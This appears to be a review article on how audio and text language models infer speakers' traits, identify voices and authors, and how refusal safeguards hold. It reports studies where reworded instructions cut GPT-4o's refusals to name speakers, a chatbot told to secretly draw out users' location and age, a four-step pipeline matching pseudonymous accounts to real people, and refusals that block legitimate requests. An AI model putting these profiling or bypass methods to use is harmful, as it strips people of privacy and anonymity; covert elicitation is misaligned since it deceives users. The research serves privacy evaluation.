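They then compared this rate, for the model's most frequent class, with the rate for the same class when the model received recordings of real speakers. If a model outputs "middle income" 90% of the time both with and without audio, its answers probably don't depend on the voice. MERaLiON and Kimi-Audio behaved much like this, while the answers of Qwen3-Omni-Flash and MiniCPM-o changed a great deal when audio was added. Such a change shows that the sound affects the answer, though the new answer may still be wrong.

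MERaLiON nevertheless had the second-highest score for income, 51.7%. A model that always gives the same answer is right for whatever share of speakers that answer fits, so this score would make sense if about half the speakers belonged to one income class. The classes would then be unbalanced, and the proper baseline would be about 50% instead of 33%. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's lead over a model that ignores the voice would shrink from 28 percentage points to about 10.

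The choice of speakers also limits how far the results apply to ordinary users. People who give public lectures speak in a practised way, often into good microphones in large rooms. One model inferred a doctorate partly from the "formal, academic setting", a clue that would be missing from a call to a clinic. The income labels are especially doubtful, because official biographies seldom state a salary. The paper also describes no step to exclude lectures that the models might have encountered in training. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

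### When reasoning helps

Wang, Lin and colleagues compared models' direct answers with the answers they gave when they first had to describe the voice and reason step by step. Reasoning raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy by 7.0 percentage points on education, 10.8 on income and 22.1 on accent. It lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy on income by 13.7 points and Qwen2.5-Omni's on weight by 23.5.

The paper reports a 4.5-fold improvement on accent. The model's score of 28.4% in the main results is about 4.5 times 6.3%, which fits the reported improvement only if the main results already include reasoning. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's scores for direct answers would then be roughly 50% on income, 51% on education and 6% on accent. The accent score is less than half of what guessing would achieve, so the model must often have given unusable answers before it was told to reason. Some of the improvement may therefore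 come from clearer answers rather than better analysis of the audio.

Reasoning could also help models identify accents, because many signs of an accent are easy to put into words. In one example, a model's reasoning listed an even rhythm, confusion between "l" and "r", and an extra vowel that turned "bags" into "bag-su", and concluded that the speaker was Japanese. A language model's training text probably includes a good deal about Japanese accents, so the model can use such a list. There is no comparable list for a person's weight. A model that must explain its answer anyway may invent signs and base a wrong answer on them. Wang, Lin and colleagues give a similar explanation.

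When Wang, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to explain its answers, its accuracy on accent fell from 39.6% to 26.7%. It had correctly labelled one speaker Scottish, but when asked for its reasoning it labelled the same speaker American, citing among other things the "th" in "threw". The explanation supported the answer, but both were wrong. A fluent explanation of what revealed a speaker's traits is therefore not evidence that the model detected anything relevant in the audio.

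### What models can learn with training

A model that answers badly may still have information that a little training would bring out. To test this, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 227 hours of sound from 1,000 native Chinese speakers for *AudioPrivacy*. The speakers recorded themselves on their own smartphones as they sang, coughed, yawned, laughed and talked about topics they liked. They also clapped, jumped, walked and climbed stairs, so the researchers could test sounds that don't come from the voice. The 11 labelled attributes include sex, age, home region, education and several body measurements.

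Accuracy can't be compared directly between categories such as sex and measurements such as height. The researchers therefore score each model by how much of a simple baseline's error it removes, which they call relative attribute leakage gain (RALG):

for categories: RALG = 1 − (1 − F1_test) / (1 − F1_maj)

for measurements: RALG = 1 − MAE_test / MAE_med

F1_test is the model's macro-F1, and F1_maj is the macro-F1 from always naming the most common class. MAE_test is the model's average error on a measurement, and MAE_med is the average error from always guessing the middle of the range. A score of 100% means no errors, and 0% means no improvement on the baseline.

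The table gives some of the results on the 100 test speakers. The first two columns of scores are for the smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni, which the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes as a single model for text, images, audio and video. The researchers tested it as released, then trained it briefly on 800 other speakers by adjusting small added components. The third column gives the scores of the better of two classifiers they trained separately for each attribute.

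| Attribute | Model as released, speech | Model after training, speech | Best trained classifier, speech | Model after training, claps and footsteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 86% | 95% | 93% | 32% |
| Age | 0% | 38% | 32% | 11% |
| Region | 0% | 41% | 29% | 34% |
| Education | 0% | 28% | 9% | 16% |
| Height | 32% | 54% | 41% | 13% |
| Wrist circumference | 19% | 49% | 52% | 41% |
| Shoe size | 0% | 48% | 24% | 0% |

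As released, the model could identify a speaker's sex but nothing useful about age, region or education. After three passes through the training data, it did better than the baseline on all of them. Someone with a labelled dataset can therefore profile speakers much better with an existing model than a test of the released version would suggest. Some of the improvement may come from what speakers said rather than how they sounded, since people speaking freely may mention their home town or use regional words. The classifiers also received at most three seconds of each clip, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

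Age remains hard to infer even after training. Probes that Bourrel and colleagues trained on three transcription encoders also often put speakers in the wrong decade. Released models' scores also vary for reasons that have little to do with the information in a voice. In identifying a speaker's sex, the larger version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 43%, half the smaller version's score, and MiMo-Audio scored 0%.

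He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that even sounds like footsteps reveal personal attributes. Their scoring makes this look more certain than it is. If men and women are equally common, always answering "male" gives a macro-F1 of 1/3, because the score for women is zero. Tossing a coin gives 1/2. The coin toss would therefore earn an RALG of

1 − (1 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/3) = 25%

without using the recording at all. The 32% for sex from claps and footsteps is only slightly higher, and corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 0.54.

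The baseline for body measurements is weak too. Most people's measurements cluster around a typical value, and if that value is some way from the middle of the range, a model that always predicted it would beat the baseline without using the audio. MiMo-Audio may have done this, since its score for height stayed between 28.6% and 30.1% whether the recording was of speech, singing, short vocal sounds or footsteps. The trained classifiers also estimated wrist circumference slightly better from claps and footsteps than from speech. Shoe size is more convincing evidence that the voice reveals something about the body, because the trained model scored 48% from speech and 0% from claps and footsteps. Part of that difference may reflect the speaker's sex, as men tend to have larger feet.

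The same dataset shows that recognising a person is much easier than inferring their traits. In a separate speaker-verification test, all three systems had an equal error rate (EER) below 1% for speech. For coughs, yawns and other short vocal sounds, the best system had an EER of 20.7%, so even these carry some information about identity.

### Adding a second model

Another way to get more out of an audio language model is to pair it with a text model that reasons better. Wang, Yang and colleagues considered the audio models of the time too weak at reasoning to profile people well, and built a system called Gifts in which two models work together. To estimate someone's social stratum, it proceeds as follows:

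1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a text model, receives a transcript and a description of the sounds, and writes advice on what to listen for.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can process audio, listens to the recording and makes a guess.
3. Claude writes short questions about clues that should be present if the guess is right, and Gemini answers each with "True", "False" or "Uncertain".
4. Claude decides whether the guess is reasonable. If it isn't, Gemini has to make a different one, and Claude chooses between the two.
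5. Claude combines the results from several recordings of the same person.

The short questions avoid the problem with explanations because Gemini never has to write a long justification. Across 12 attributes, Gifts scored 86.7% on average, compared with 76.9% for Gemini alone and 69.6% for Claude using transcripts and descriptions. Without the short questions, Gifts' average fell to 79.5%. The largest improvements over Gemini alone were in marital status, from 66.0% to 95.7%, and health, from 78.6% to 97.8%.

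For many attributes, these scores include partial credit for near misses, so they don't show the share of people profiled correctly. The paper also gives no score for guessing on this test. The 80 people in the test are composites. The researchers took real speakers from Common Voice, gave them random attributes such as an occupation and an income, and added recordings that experts had picked as typical of each attribute. A high score for income therefore means that Gifts's answers matched the experts' ideas of what a rich or poor person's life sounds like. Gifts again did best on a second test, which used 40 characters from television dramas. Annotators had worked out the characters' attributes, including their fictional incomes, from the plot and online material.

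Much of the information in these tests came from words and surroundings. For income, Claude scored 83.5% using only transcripts and descriptions, while Gemini scored 80.6% using the recordings. For accent, where the sound matters most, Gemini scored 74.7% and Claude 23.4%. Withholding the voice from a language model, as a cascade does, would therefore protect a speaker's accent better than their income.

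The researchers also had 50 volunteers profile three of the composite people. The volunteers averaged 67.3% accuracy and took 34.7 minutes, compared with 89.8% and 8.2 minutes for Gifts. Three people are too few to compare accuracy fairly, but the difference in time is easier to believe. It matters because an attacker could run many copies of the system at once.

### Which of these abilities are unintended

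Wang, Lin and colleagues call the leakage "a significant emergent property of pre-training", meaning that models learned to infer these attributes without being trained to. This is doubtful for some attributes, because Chu and colleagues trained Qwen-Audio, the predecessor of several models in *HearSay*, to recognise a speaker's sex and age. They also trained it to identify dialects, using 2,000 hours of audio.

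Qwen2-Audio probably inherited such tasks from Qwen-Audio. Chu, Xu and colleagues say it builds on that model with more data and with task instructions in ordinary language instead of special tags. They also note that it had already been trained on Common Voice when it was tested on that collection. Common Voice includes its speakers' age, sex and accent, and Wang, Yang and colleagues used it to test how well models identify all three. Qwen2-Audio identified age correctly 68.0% of the time, compared with 17.3% for guessing. In *HearSay*, which used mostly different sources and four age groups, it scored 23.2%, slightly below guessing. Its training on Common Voice may explain part of the difference.

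Qwen-Audio's training tasks do not include income, education, social stratum, weight or health. An ability to infer these would be a better example of what Song and Shmatikov call overlearning than its ability to infer sex, which its developers explicitly trained it to do. However, the evidence is weakest for the untrained attributes and most reliable for sex. If a model's training labels are unknown, this distinction can't be made, because the same score could come from labelled examples or from overlearning.

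### Decisions affected by a voice

In all these tests, researchers asked the model directly about the speaker. He, Qi and colleagues instead tested whether the voice affected a promotion decision when the model wasn't asked about it. GPT-4o recommended 65% of the male voices for promotion and 34.8% of the female ones, although all 43 voices used the same words to describe themselves as great construction workers.

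That is 13 of 20 male voices and 8 of 23 female voices. If sex made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100, according to Fisher's exact test. The result is suggestive, but a larger set of voices could overturn it. When the voices claimed to be great makeup salespeople, the model again favoured the men, by 45% to 26%, but chance could more easily explain this smaller gap.

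The gap nearly or completely disappeared in some other tasks. When asked whether a speaker should apply to be a carpenter or a housekeeper, GPT-4o chose carpenter for 75% of the male voices and 70% of the female ones. When asked whether a student giving a presentation sounded confident, it answered yes for all 43 voices. A single test on one task therefore can't establish whether a model is biased in general.

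The promotion test gives firmer evidence that the voice mattered in some way. The researchers set GPT-4o to always choose its most likely answer, to keep its outputs reproducible. Yet 21 voices received a recommendation and 22 did not, so something in the sound must have affected the decisions, whether the speaker's sex, pace, accent or some quirk of the synthetic voice. A cascade with accurate transcription should have given everyone the same answer.

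Another of their tests shows that GPT-4o could have acted on a speaker's sex, even though it had refused to state it when asked outright. The researchers instructed it to offer software engineers a minimum of $50,000 if they were women and $80,000 if they were men, and gave it only the applicants' voices. Its offers matched the speaker's sex in 42 of 43 cases (97.7%). The instructions told the model to discriminate, so the test doesn't show that it would do so unasked.

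## Conversational models that recognise voices, and how well refusals hold

GPT-4o could match salary offers to speakers' sex, but it refused to state their sex because OpenAI had trained it to refuse some questions about voices. The rules for these refusals are in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's account of the model's risks and safety test results. OpenAI first had more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, look for harmful behaviour, and then built measurable tests based on what they found.

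One risk with GPT-4o was speaker identification, where the model names someone from the voice alone. OpenAI considered this a threat to privacy, particularly for private individuals, and a possible aid to surveillance. It trained the model to refuse to identify people by voice, but to answer when the words identify the speaker. For example, the model should name Abraham Lincoln if someone in a recording says "four score and seven years ago", but refuse to name a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence.

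OpenAI divided questions about a speaker's traits by whether the sound could plausibly answer them. It called guesses about intelligence, race, occupation, religion or criminal history *ungrounded inference*, because a voice recording can't establish these traits, and trained the model to refuse. It used the term *sensitive trait attribution* for inferences a listener could plausibly make from the sound, such as accent or nationality, and trained the model to hedge, for example by answering that a speaker sounds British.

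The table gives the share of test requests that an early version and the released version handled as OpenAI intended.

| Request | Intended response | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a speaker from the voice alone | Refuse | 83% | 98% |
| Name a speaker whom the words identify | Answer | 70% | 83% |
| Infer a personal trait | Refuse or hedge, depending on the trait | 60% | 84% |

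These scores measure how the model responded to requests, not how many voices it could have named. OpenAI also made many of its audio tests by converting written requests to synthetic speech, and warned that these recordings might not represent real users' intonation or background noise. Such tests can check how a model responds when someone asks it to name a speaker, but not whether it recognises a real celebrity's voice.

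### What developers report about current models

OpenAI has published less about this risk for its newer voice models. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers GPT-Live-1, which the company made the default voice model for paying ChatGPT users in July 2026. Testers examined speaker identification and the identification of sensitive traits, starting with a version that had no safety training. OpenAI reports that later rounds of testing confirmed its safeguards were robust, but the card gives no figures for either kind of identification, including how often the model refused to name a speaker. The card does include scores for handling "personal data", 0.96 on difficult requests from real users and 0.97 on synthetic ones, but does not link them to voice recognition.

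Google's recent model cards give no figures either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) lists six kinds of harmful content that its safety policies cover, including hate speech and unsound medical advice, but the list does not include recognising people by voice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) contains no results on speaker identification or trait inference. Both refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for risks and mitigations.

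Without the missing figures, outsiders can't check whether refusals have become more or less reliable since 2024, though both companies may still be testing them. Meanwhile, Google's *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* advertises that the model is better than its predecessor at recognising pitch and pace. This makes conversation more natural, but pitch is also a cue to a speaker's sex and identity.

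### Naming 12 public figures

An outside test gives a better idea of what GPT-4o could do when it didn't refuse. For *The Model Hears You* (2025), He, Qi and colleagues collected 150 clips of each of 12 public figures from YouTube videos that first appeared after the summer of 2024. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, so the model could not have memorised these recordings. The researchers discarded every clip whose speaker GPT-4o could name from the transcript alone. They then played it the remaining clips under five versions of the instructions and took the most common answer.

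They repeated the procedure with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open model Qwen2-Audio. "Correct" in the table is the share of answered clips for which the model gave the right name.

| Speaker | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o refused | Gemini correct | Qwen2-Audio correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, politician | 100.0% | 16.1% | 50.0% | 15.6% |
| Kamala Harris, politician | 72.1% | 6.9% | 32.2% | 0% |
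| Grant Sanderson, YouTuber | 70.1% | 7.4% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Barack Obama, politician | 64.4% | 2.2% | 35.3% | 23.1% |
| Vandana Shiva, activist | 52.7% | 1.5% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Samuel Jackson, actor | 49.2% | 2.4% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Andrew Ng, researcher | 43.7% | 3.1% | 12.4% | 7.1% |
| Billie Eilish, singer | 42.6% | 10.5% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Nikki Glaser, comedian | 40.7% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Fei-Fei Li, researcher | 35.7% | 3.1% | 30.2% | 0% |
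| Jimmy Donaldson, YouTuber | 31.8% | 2.3% | 25.5% | 0% |
| Ocean Vuong, poet | 11.5% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 0% |

Averaged over the 12 people, GPT-4o named the speaker correctly 51% of the time, Gemini 24% and Qwen2-Audio 4%. The models had no list of names to choose from, so blind guessing would almost always fail.

Simple changes to the instructions reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate to between 1.5% and 16.1%. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure of 98%, because a model can refuse nearly every request in one set of tests and still answer most requests that come with different instructions. The weakness matters most when other companies build on a model, since they write its standing instructions. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September 2026 and promised them more control over how their voice agents speak and act (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). According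 to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 to developers in November, and the new version follows instructions better. It is unknown whether different instructions would reduce these models' refusals as they did GPT-4o's.

Gemini almost never refused, and Qwen2-Audio never refused directly. He et al. suggest that neither model had much safety training for this task. Qwen2-Audio often gave no name at all, and it gave some irrelevant answers, such as "This is a rhombus". The researchers rightly attribute its low scores to poor ability rather than effective safeguards.

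Removing the clips whose speakers GPT-4o could identify from the transcript alone was sensible, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the voice from that of the words. A transcript about mathematics may not be enough to identify Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, but the same transcript combined with a young American man's voice might be. Background music or the sound of a familiar studio could also help. A stricter test would use a recording of someone else speaking the same words. If the model still named Sanderson, the words must have helped.

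The scores also measure how often GPT-4o named Trump when it heard him, for example, but not how often it named him when it heard someone else. A model that gave the most famous name for any roughly similar voice would score well on that name. This could inflate some of GPT-4o's results, but it can't explain all of them, since the model correctly named 12 quite different people. The comparison between models is also approximate, because the researchers filtered the clips separately for each model.

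### Why fame matters, and what a reference recording would change

A model can learn to name a public figure from recordings that carry the person's name in a title, caption or transcript. GPT-4o's training data included web pages, audio and video, so the model may have learned to connect voices with names this way. OpenAI says it filtered the data to reduce personal information, but the names of politicians and performers appear on many public recordings. This would explain why the model always recognised Trump and seldom recognised Vuong.

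Fame alone doesn't explain how often GPT-4o recognised each speaker. Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, has a far larger audience than Sanderson, yet the model recognised Sanderson more than twice as often. Sanderson usually narrates alone, while Donaldson's videos are full of other people and noise. A model may learn a voice better from long stretches of clear speech under one name than from a larger number of chaotic recordings. Differences between the test clips could also explain the gap.

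Most people have few or no public recordings with their name attached, and the test included nobody like that. He and colleagues nevertheless write that the ability "generalizes beyond this population", though in an earlier version of the study they wrote only that it might be relevant to private individuals. The results support the earlier, more cautious wording. If a patient who has never appeared in public sends a voice message to a clinic, there is no reason to expect the clinic's model to identify the patient by voice, but it may still give a wrong name. Gemini always gave a name when it answered, and if it did the same with strangers, it would attribute their words to other people.

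Someone with a named clip of the patient could supply it along with an anonymous message and ask whether the voices match. The model would then need to compare two voices rather than recall a name from its training. He et al. did not test this, so their scores are little help in judging how easily an employer or relative with a recording could identify a private individual.

There is some evidence that conversational models retain enough detail about an unfamiliar voice to make such a comparison. In testing, OpenAI found rare cases in which GPT-4o unintentionally replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. To do that, the model must have carried detailed information about the voice from input to output, though it didn't need the user's name. This shows that the model can retain such detail for people who aren't celebrities, but it doesn't prove that the model could compare two speakers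 reliably.

OpenAI's safeguard was a separate classifier that compared the model's speech with the approved voices and stopped the output if it matched none of them. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from those voices, and 96% of the English outputs it flagged were real deviations.

### Which questions models refuse

The *HearSay* benchmark asked 13 models about speakers' traits and measured both accuracy and refusals. The table gives the share of questions that models refused. Its last two columns show the rates for six of the nine open models before and after Wang, Lin and colleagues added an instruction not to infer personal attributes.

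| Attribute | GPT-4o-Audio | Nine open models | Six models, no added instruction | Six models, defensive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 100% | 11.5% | 17.1% | 54.4% |
| Income | 94.2% | 20.1% | 27.76% | 99.93% |
| Education | 65.0% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 58.0% |
| Sex | 63.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Accent | 54.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 14.5% |
| Social stratum | 49.3% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 55.2% |
| Age | 25.9% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 31.6% |
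| Health | 20.2% | 10.2% | 15.0% | 43.7% |

(For weight with the defensive instruction, the paper prints an average of 37.7%, but its figures for the six models average 54.4%.)

Most open models refused almost no questions until the researchers added the instruction, but a few exceptions raise the averages. Without it, MiniCPM-o refused 95.5% of income questions and 85.4% of health questions, and Qwen-Omni-Turbo refused 64.5% of income questions. The other seven open models refused 11% or fewer of the income questions.

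GPT-4o-Audio was much stricter, and probably avoided answering more often than its refusal rates show. Of the questions about the speaker's sex, it refused 63.4% and answered 4.3% correctly, so only about 12% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of those answers must have been evasive without being counted as refusals. The model also refused more than half the questions about accent, although OpenAI's own policy calls for a hedged answer.

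The defensive instruction worked best on traits the models were bad at inferring. It raised refusals on income to nearly 100%, but the open models' average accuracy on income was worse than guessing. It made no difference for sex, which those models could nearly always identify, and it did little to protect accent, the next most reliable inference. The models may have learned from text that income is private, whereas people mention each other's sex all the time. The instruction mostly prevented unreliable guesses, which has some value because an employer could act on a wrong guess about someone's class, but it does little for a person who wants to keep an easily heard trait private.

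The instruction's effect also varied widely between models and attributes. MERaLiON refused 99.8% of questions about income, up from none, but still answered every question about weight and health. Qwen3-Omni-Flash refused 99.1% of questions about weight but only 0.5% of questions about age. A company that tested the instruction on only one attribute or model could easily overestimate how well it works.

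Wang, Lin and colleagues left attempts to defeat the instruction for later work, but He and colleagues created a similar conflict in a test of emotion recognition. They used 174 clips of actors saying neutral sentences in a happy or angry tone. They instructed the models not to infer emotions in a workplace, but pressed them to do so with a request set in a law office. GPT-4o refused for only 43.1% of the clips, and Gemini refused for none. The same models always refused when given only the transcripts.

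He and colleagues conclude that the models recognised a workplace when given only text, but that the sound of the voice overrode the rule. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, which is that the sentences were neutral, so a model given only the transcript had no emotion to report and withheld little by refusing. Either way, developers can't assume that a rule that works on text will also work on speech.

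In this test, GPT-4o correctly labelled 84.6% of the happy clips it answered but only 48.3% of the angry ones. It therefore called about half the angry speakers happy. The 84.6% score partly reflects a preference for that answer, so it overstates how well GPT-4o distinguished the two emotions.

### Refusing and being unable

Refusal training rewards a model for refusing certain requests, and the model can learn to refuse while its embeddings still contain the speaker's identity. The model can then still use that information in other tasks, such as making salary offers, and anyone who can probe the embeddings can extract it.

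A refusal rate can't show how capable a model is. GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight, but it may have had little ability to judge weight anyway, since the open models' average was exactly what guessing would achieve. On speaker identification, GPT-4o was much more capable than its refusals suggested. Qwen2-Audio had few safeguards against naming speakers but could name hardly any of them. To find out whether a model that refuses has the ability, a tester has to get past the refusal, either by changing the instructions or by setting a task that depends on the trait without asking for it.

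Refusals still protect people from casual misuse. Most users will ask a direct question and accept the answer, so a model that declines to name the stranger in a recording stops many of them. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also combine refusals with other measures, which may draw attention to someone who repeatedly tries to get around a refusal. For GPT-Live, OpenAI describes checks on speech during the conversation, the ability to end a call, and enforcement against abuse.

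These additional measures don't apply when someone downloads an open model and runs it privately, because that person writes the instructions and can leave out the defensive one. They can also retrain the model. Qwen2.5-Omni learned to infer age and region from a small amount of training, which suggests that weakening a refusal might not take much training either.

Refusals can also block legitimate requests. GPT-4o correctly handled only 83% of the requests in which it should have named the speaker, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model may refuse to identify the source of a famous quotation. A stricter rule about accents could similarly hinder a language learner who wants help with pronunciation. Developers who rely on refusals have to weigh these drawbacks against the protection refusals provide. A model that never learned to connect names with voices would not need to refuse when a user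 asked who was speaking.

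## What written words alone reveal about their author

A cascade keeps the patient's voice from the language model but still passes on the words, which can help identify their author in two ways. They can contain or imply facts, such as a town, a job or a date, and each fact narrows the set of people who could have written them. They can also show habits of style, which may link a text to the same person's other writing even when the two texts share no facts.

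### From three remarks to two people

Suppose someone on an anonymous forum complains about waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work. This manoeuvre, in which drivers turn right from the left-hand lane, is typical of Melbourne, a city of about 5 million people. In another discussion the same person mentions a night shift in a hospital pharmacy. If 1 in 2,500 residents works in one, 2,000 candidates remain. Later the person writes that their twins start school on Monday. If that is true of 1 in 1,000 residents, the number of candidates falls to

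5,000,000 × 1/2,500 × 1/1,000 = 2

The two fractions are invented, but rare jobs and family events reduce the number of possible authors this quickly. Multiplying the fractions assumes that the facts are unrelated. If an author has already mentioned working in a pharmacy, a remark about handling prescriptions adds almost nothing, because nearly everyone who works there handles them.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes GPT-4 inferring Melbourne from a comment that mentions a hook turn. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known measurement of how few facts suffice, Latanya Sweeney's estimate that zip code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of the US population. To get from two candidates to a name, an attacker still needs a source that lists the same facts beside names, such as a professional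 networking site.

Stylometry, the measurement of writing habits, traditionally counts features of a text. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) includes average word length, the number of distinct words and the share of words that occur only once among these features. Language models can also capture an author's habits without such a list. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model from scratch on each of eight authors' books. Each model predicted unseen text by the author it was trained on better than text by the others. The researchers used the method to support Ruth Plumly Thompson's authorship of the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name.

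### Inferring traits from forum posts

Staab and colleagues ran the first large test of attribute inference by chat models, using 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and recording every trait they could infer, how certain they were and how hard each inference was. They then gave nine models each person's comments and asked for three guesses per trait, ranked by likelihood.

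GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 51% on first guesses and the largest 66%. The table shows GPT-4's results for labels the researchers were at least "quite certain" of, and the share of the 520 profiles that had such a label.

| Trait | Profiles with a label | GPT-4's first guess correct |
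|---|---|---|
| Sex | 54% | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 8% | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 32% | 91.5% |
| Location | 45% | 86.2% |
| Age | 23% | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 14% | 71.6% |
| Education | 22% | 67.8% |
| Income | 8% | 62.5% |

The 85.5% score measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who could be wrong, because the researchers didn't ask the Reddit users about themselves. It also covers only the traits those readers could infer, about a quarter of the 4,160 combinations of profile and trait. GPT-4 could therefore infer most of what a person could, but the study doesn't show that it could work out most people's income from their posts.

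The human readers had an easier task in some respects, because they could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web when a case was hard. They needed the forum's name to assign 51 of the labels, but GPT-4 inferred many of these labels from the comments alone. Staab and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 did the work at a hundredth of the cost and in 1/240 of the time, which makes it practical to profile a whole forum.

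Removing sensitive words gave limited protection. The researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanks out places, names, organisations, dates, ages and numbers. Such a tool can delete "Melbourne" but leave "hook turn", another clue to the city. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for traits that users had stated openly, but by only about 8 points for those that human readers had found hardest to infer.

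A chatbot can also draw such clues out of people. Staab and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to be a pleasant conversation partner while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. For ethical reasons, they tested it on users simulated by GPT-4, which had instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59% of the time. Real people might be more or less careful than the simulated users.

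Later work has automated the profiling further and corrected some weaknesses of the earlier design. Lermen and colleagues describe AutoProfiler, a 2025 system in which four cooperating AI agents extract traits from pseudonymous accounts, with a reported accuracy of 85% to 92%. Staab and colleagues asked for three guesses, whereas a prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) tells the model to answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support an inference, and not to rely on stereotypes. *InferPriv* (2026) examines messages that an AI assistant writes for a user whose stored memories it can access. A second model, which sees only the message, tries to guess a private trait. For example, a request for a particular meal might hint at an illness or a religion.

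### Matching pseudonymous accounts to people

Lermen and colleagues went from inferring traits to identifying individuals. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew the right answers because these people had linked to LinkedIn from their forum accounts. Before the test, a language model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers.

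The attack has four steps:

1. A language model summarises each person's posts or profile as a list of facts, such as jobs, interests and places.
2. The software turns each summary into an embedding and finds the 100 forum users whose embeddings are closest to the LinkedIn profile's.
3. One model picks the likeliest of the 100 or declines to choose. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then checks the pair in detail.
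4. The stronger model states how confident it is, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen level.

With the confidence level set so that 99% of its proposed matches were correct (99% precision), the attack found the right account for 45.1% of the 987 people (45.1% recall). It identified about 445 people correctly and proposed four or five wrong accounts.

The comparison without a language model reached a recall of 0.1% at the same precision. It adapted a well-known attack from the 2000s that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named film reviewers, and compared people on 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages. Since that attack was designed for film ratings, an older method built for this task might have done better. Stopping after the embedding search gave a recall of 4.4%, which is a fairer baseline for judging what the reasoning added. Most of the improvement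 therefore came from letting models compare the candidates.

The attack relies mainly on what people say, with style as one clue among many, so it works less well when people reveal little. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets, reduced both to film titles, ratings and dates, and tried to match them. Recall was only 2.8% at 99% precision. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for people who mentioned one film in both sets to 48.1% for those who mentioned ten or more.

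In a simpler version that needs no database, the researchers gave an AI agent with web search a summary of a Hacker News user's posts and asked who the person was. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 users (67%) and gave 25 wrong names, a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

People who had linked a forum account to a LinkedIn page were easier to find than most, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. They weren't trying to hide, and had probably mentioned an employer or a project many times. The best evidence on people who expected anonymity comes from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but they had no list of participants to check them against.

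Precision also depends on whether the person being sought is in the database at all. Let π be the share of searches for which a true match exists. Lermen and colleagues give the relation

Precision(π) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

TPR is recall. FMR is how often the attack picks a wrong account for someone whose account is in the database, and FPIR is how often it picks an account for someone who has none there. Suppose recall is 45% and both error rates are 0.45%. Then 99% of the proposed matches are right if everyone has an account in the database, but only half are right if one person in 100 does.

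An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most certain matches. For Reddit histories split at a one-year gap, Lermen and colleagues estimate that, at 90% precision, their method would still find about 9% of the people who have a match, even if only one search in 10,000 had one.

Training language models to refuse probably won't prevent them from being used to identify a text's author, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Limiting how much data outsiders can download from a forum may help more.

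### Naming the author of unpublished prose

A chat model may be able to identify an author without a search if its training data contained enough of the author's writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper tests new models by pasting in her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 identified her in April 2026.

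Piper describes the tests in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. The first text was 125 words from the start of a political column, the kind of writing she is known for. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different well-known writer. Opus 4.7 also named her as the author of a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. To rule out hints from her account, she used a private mode, repeated the test through the developer interface and had a friend run it on another computer.

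Other writers got similar results with different amounts of text. Megan McArdle tried this for the *Washington Post*, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). Passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) report that Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of an old manuscript to identify her and 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel, but only 124 words of a eulogy for her mother. *Claude knows who you are*, a LessWrong post, reports that the model recognised two less famous bloggers but failed to recognise one of them from a much shorter passage.

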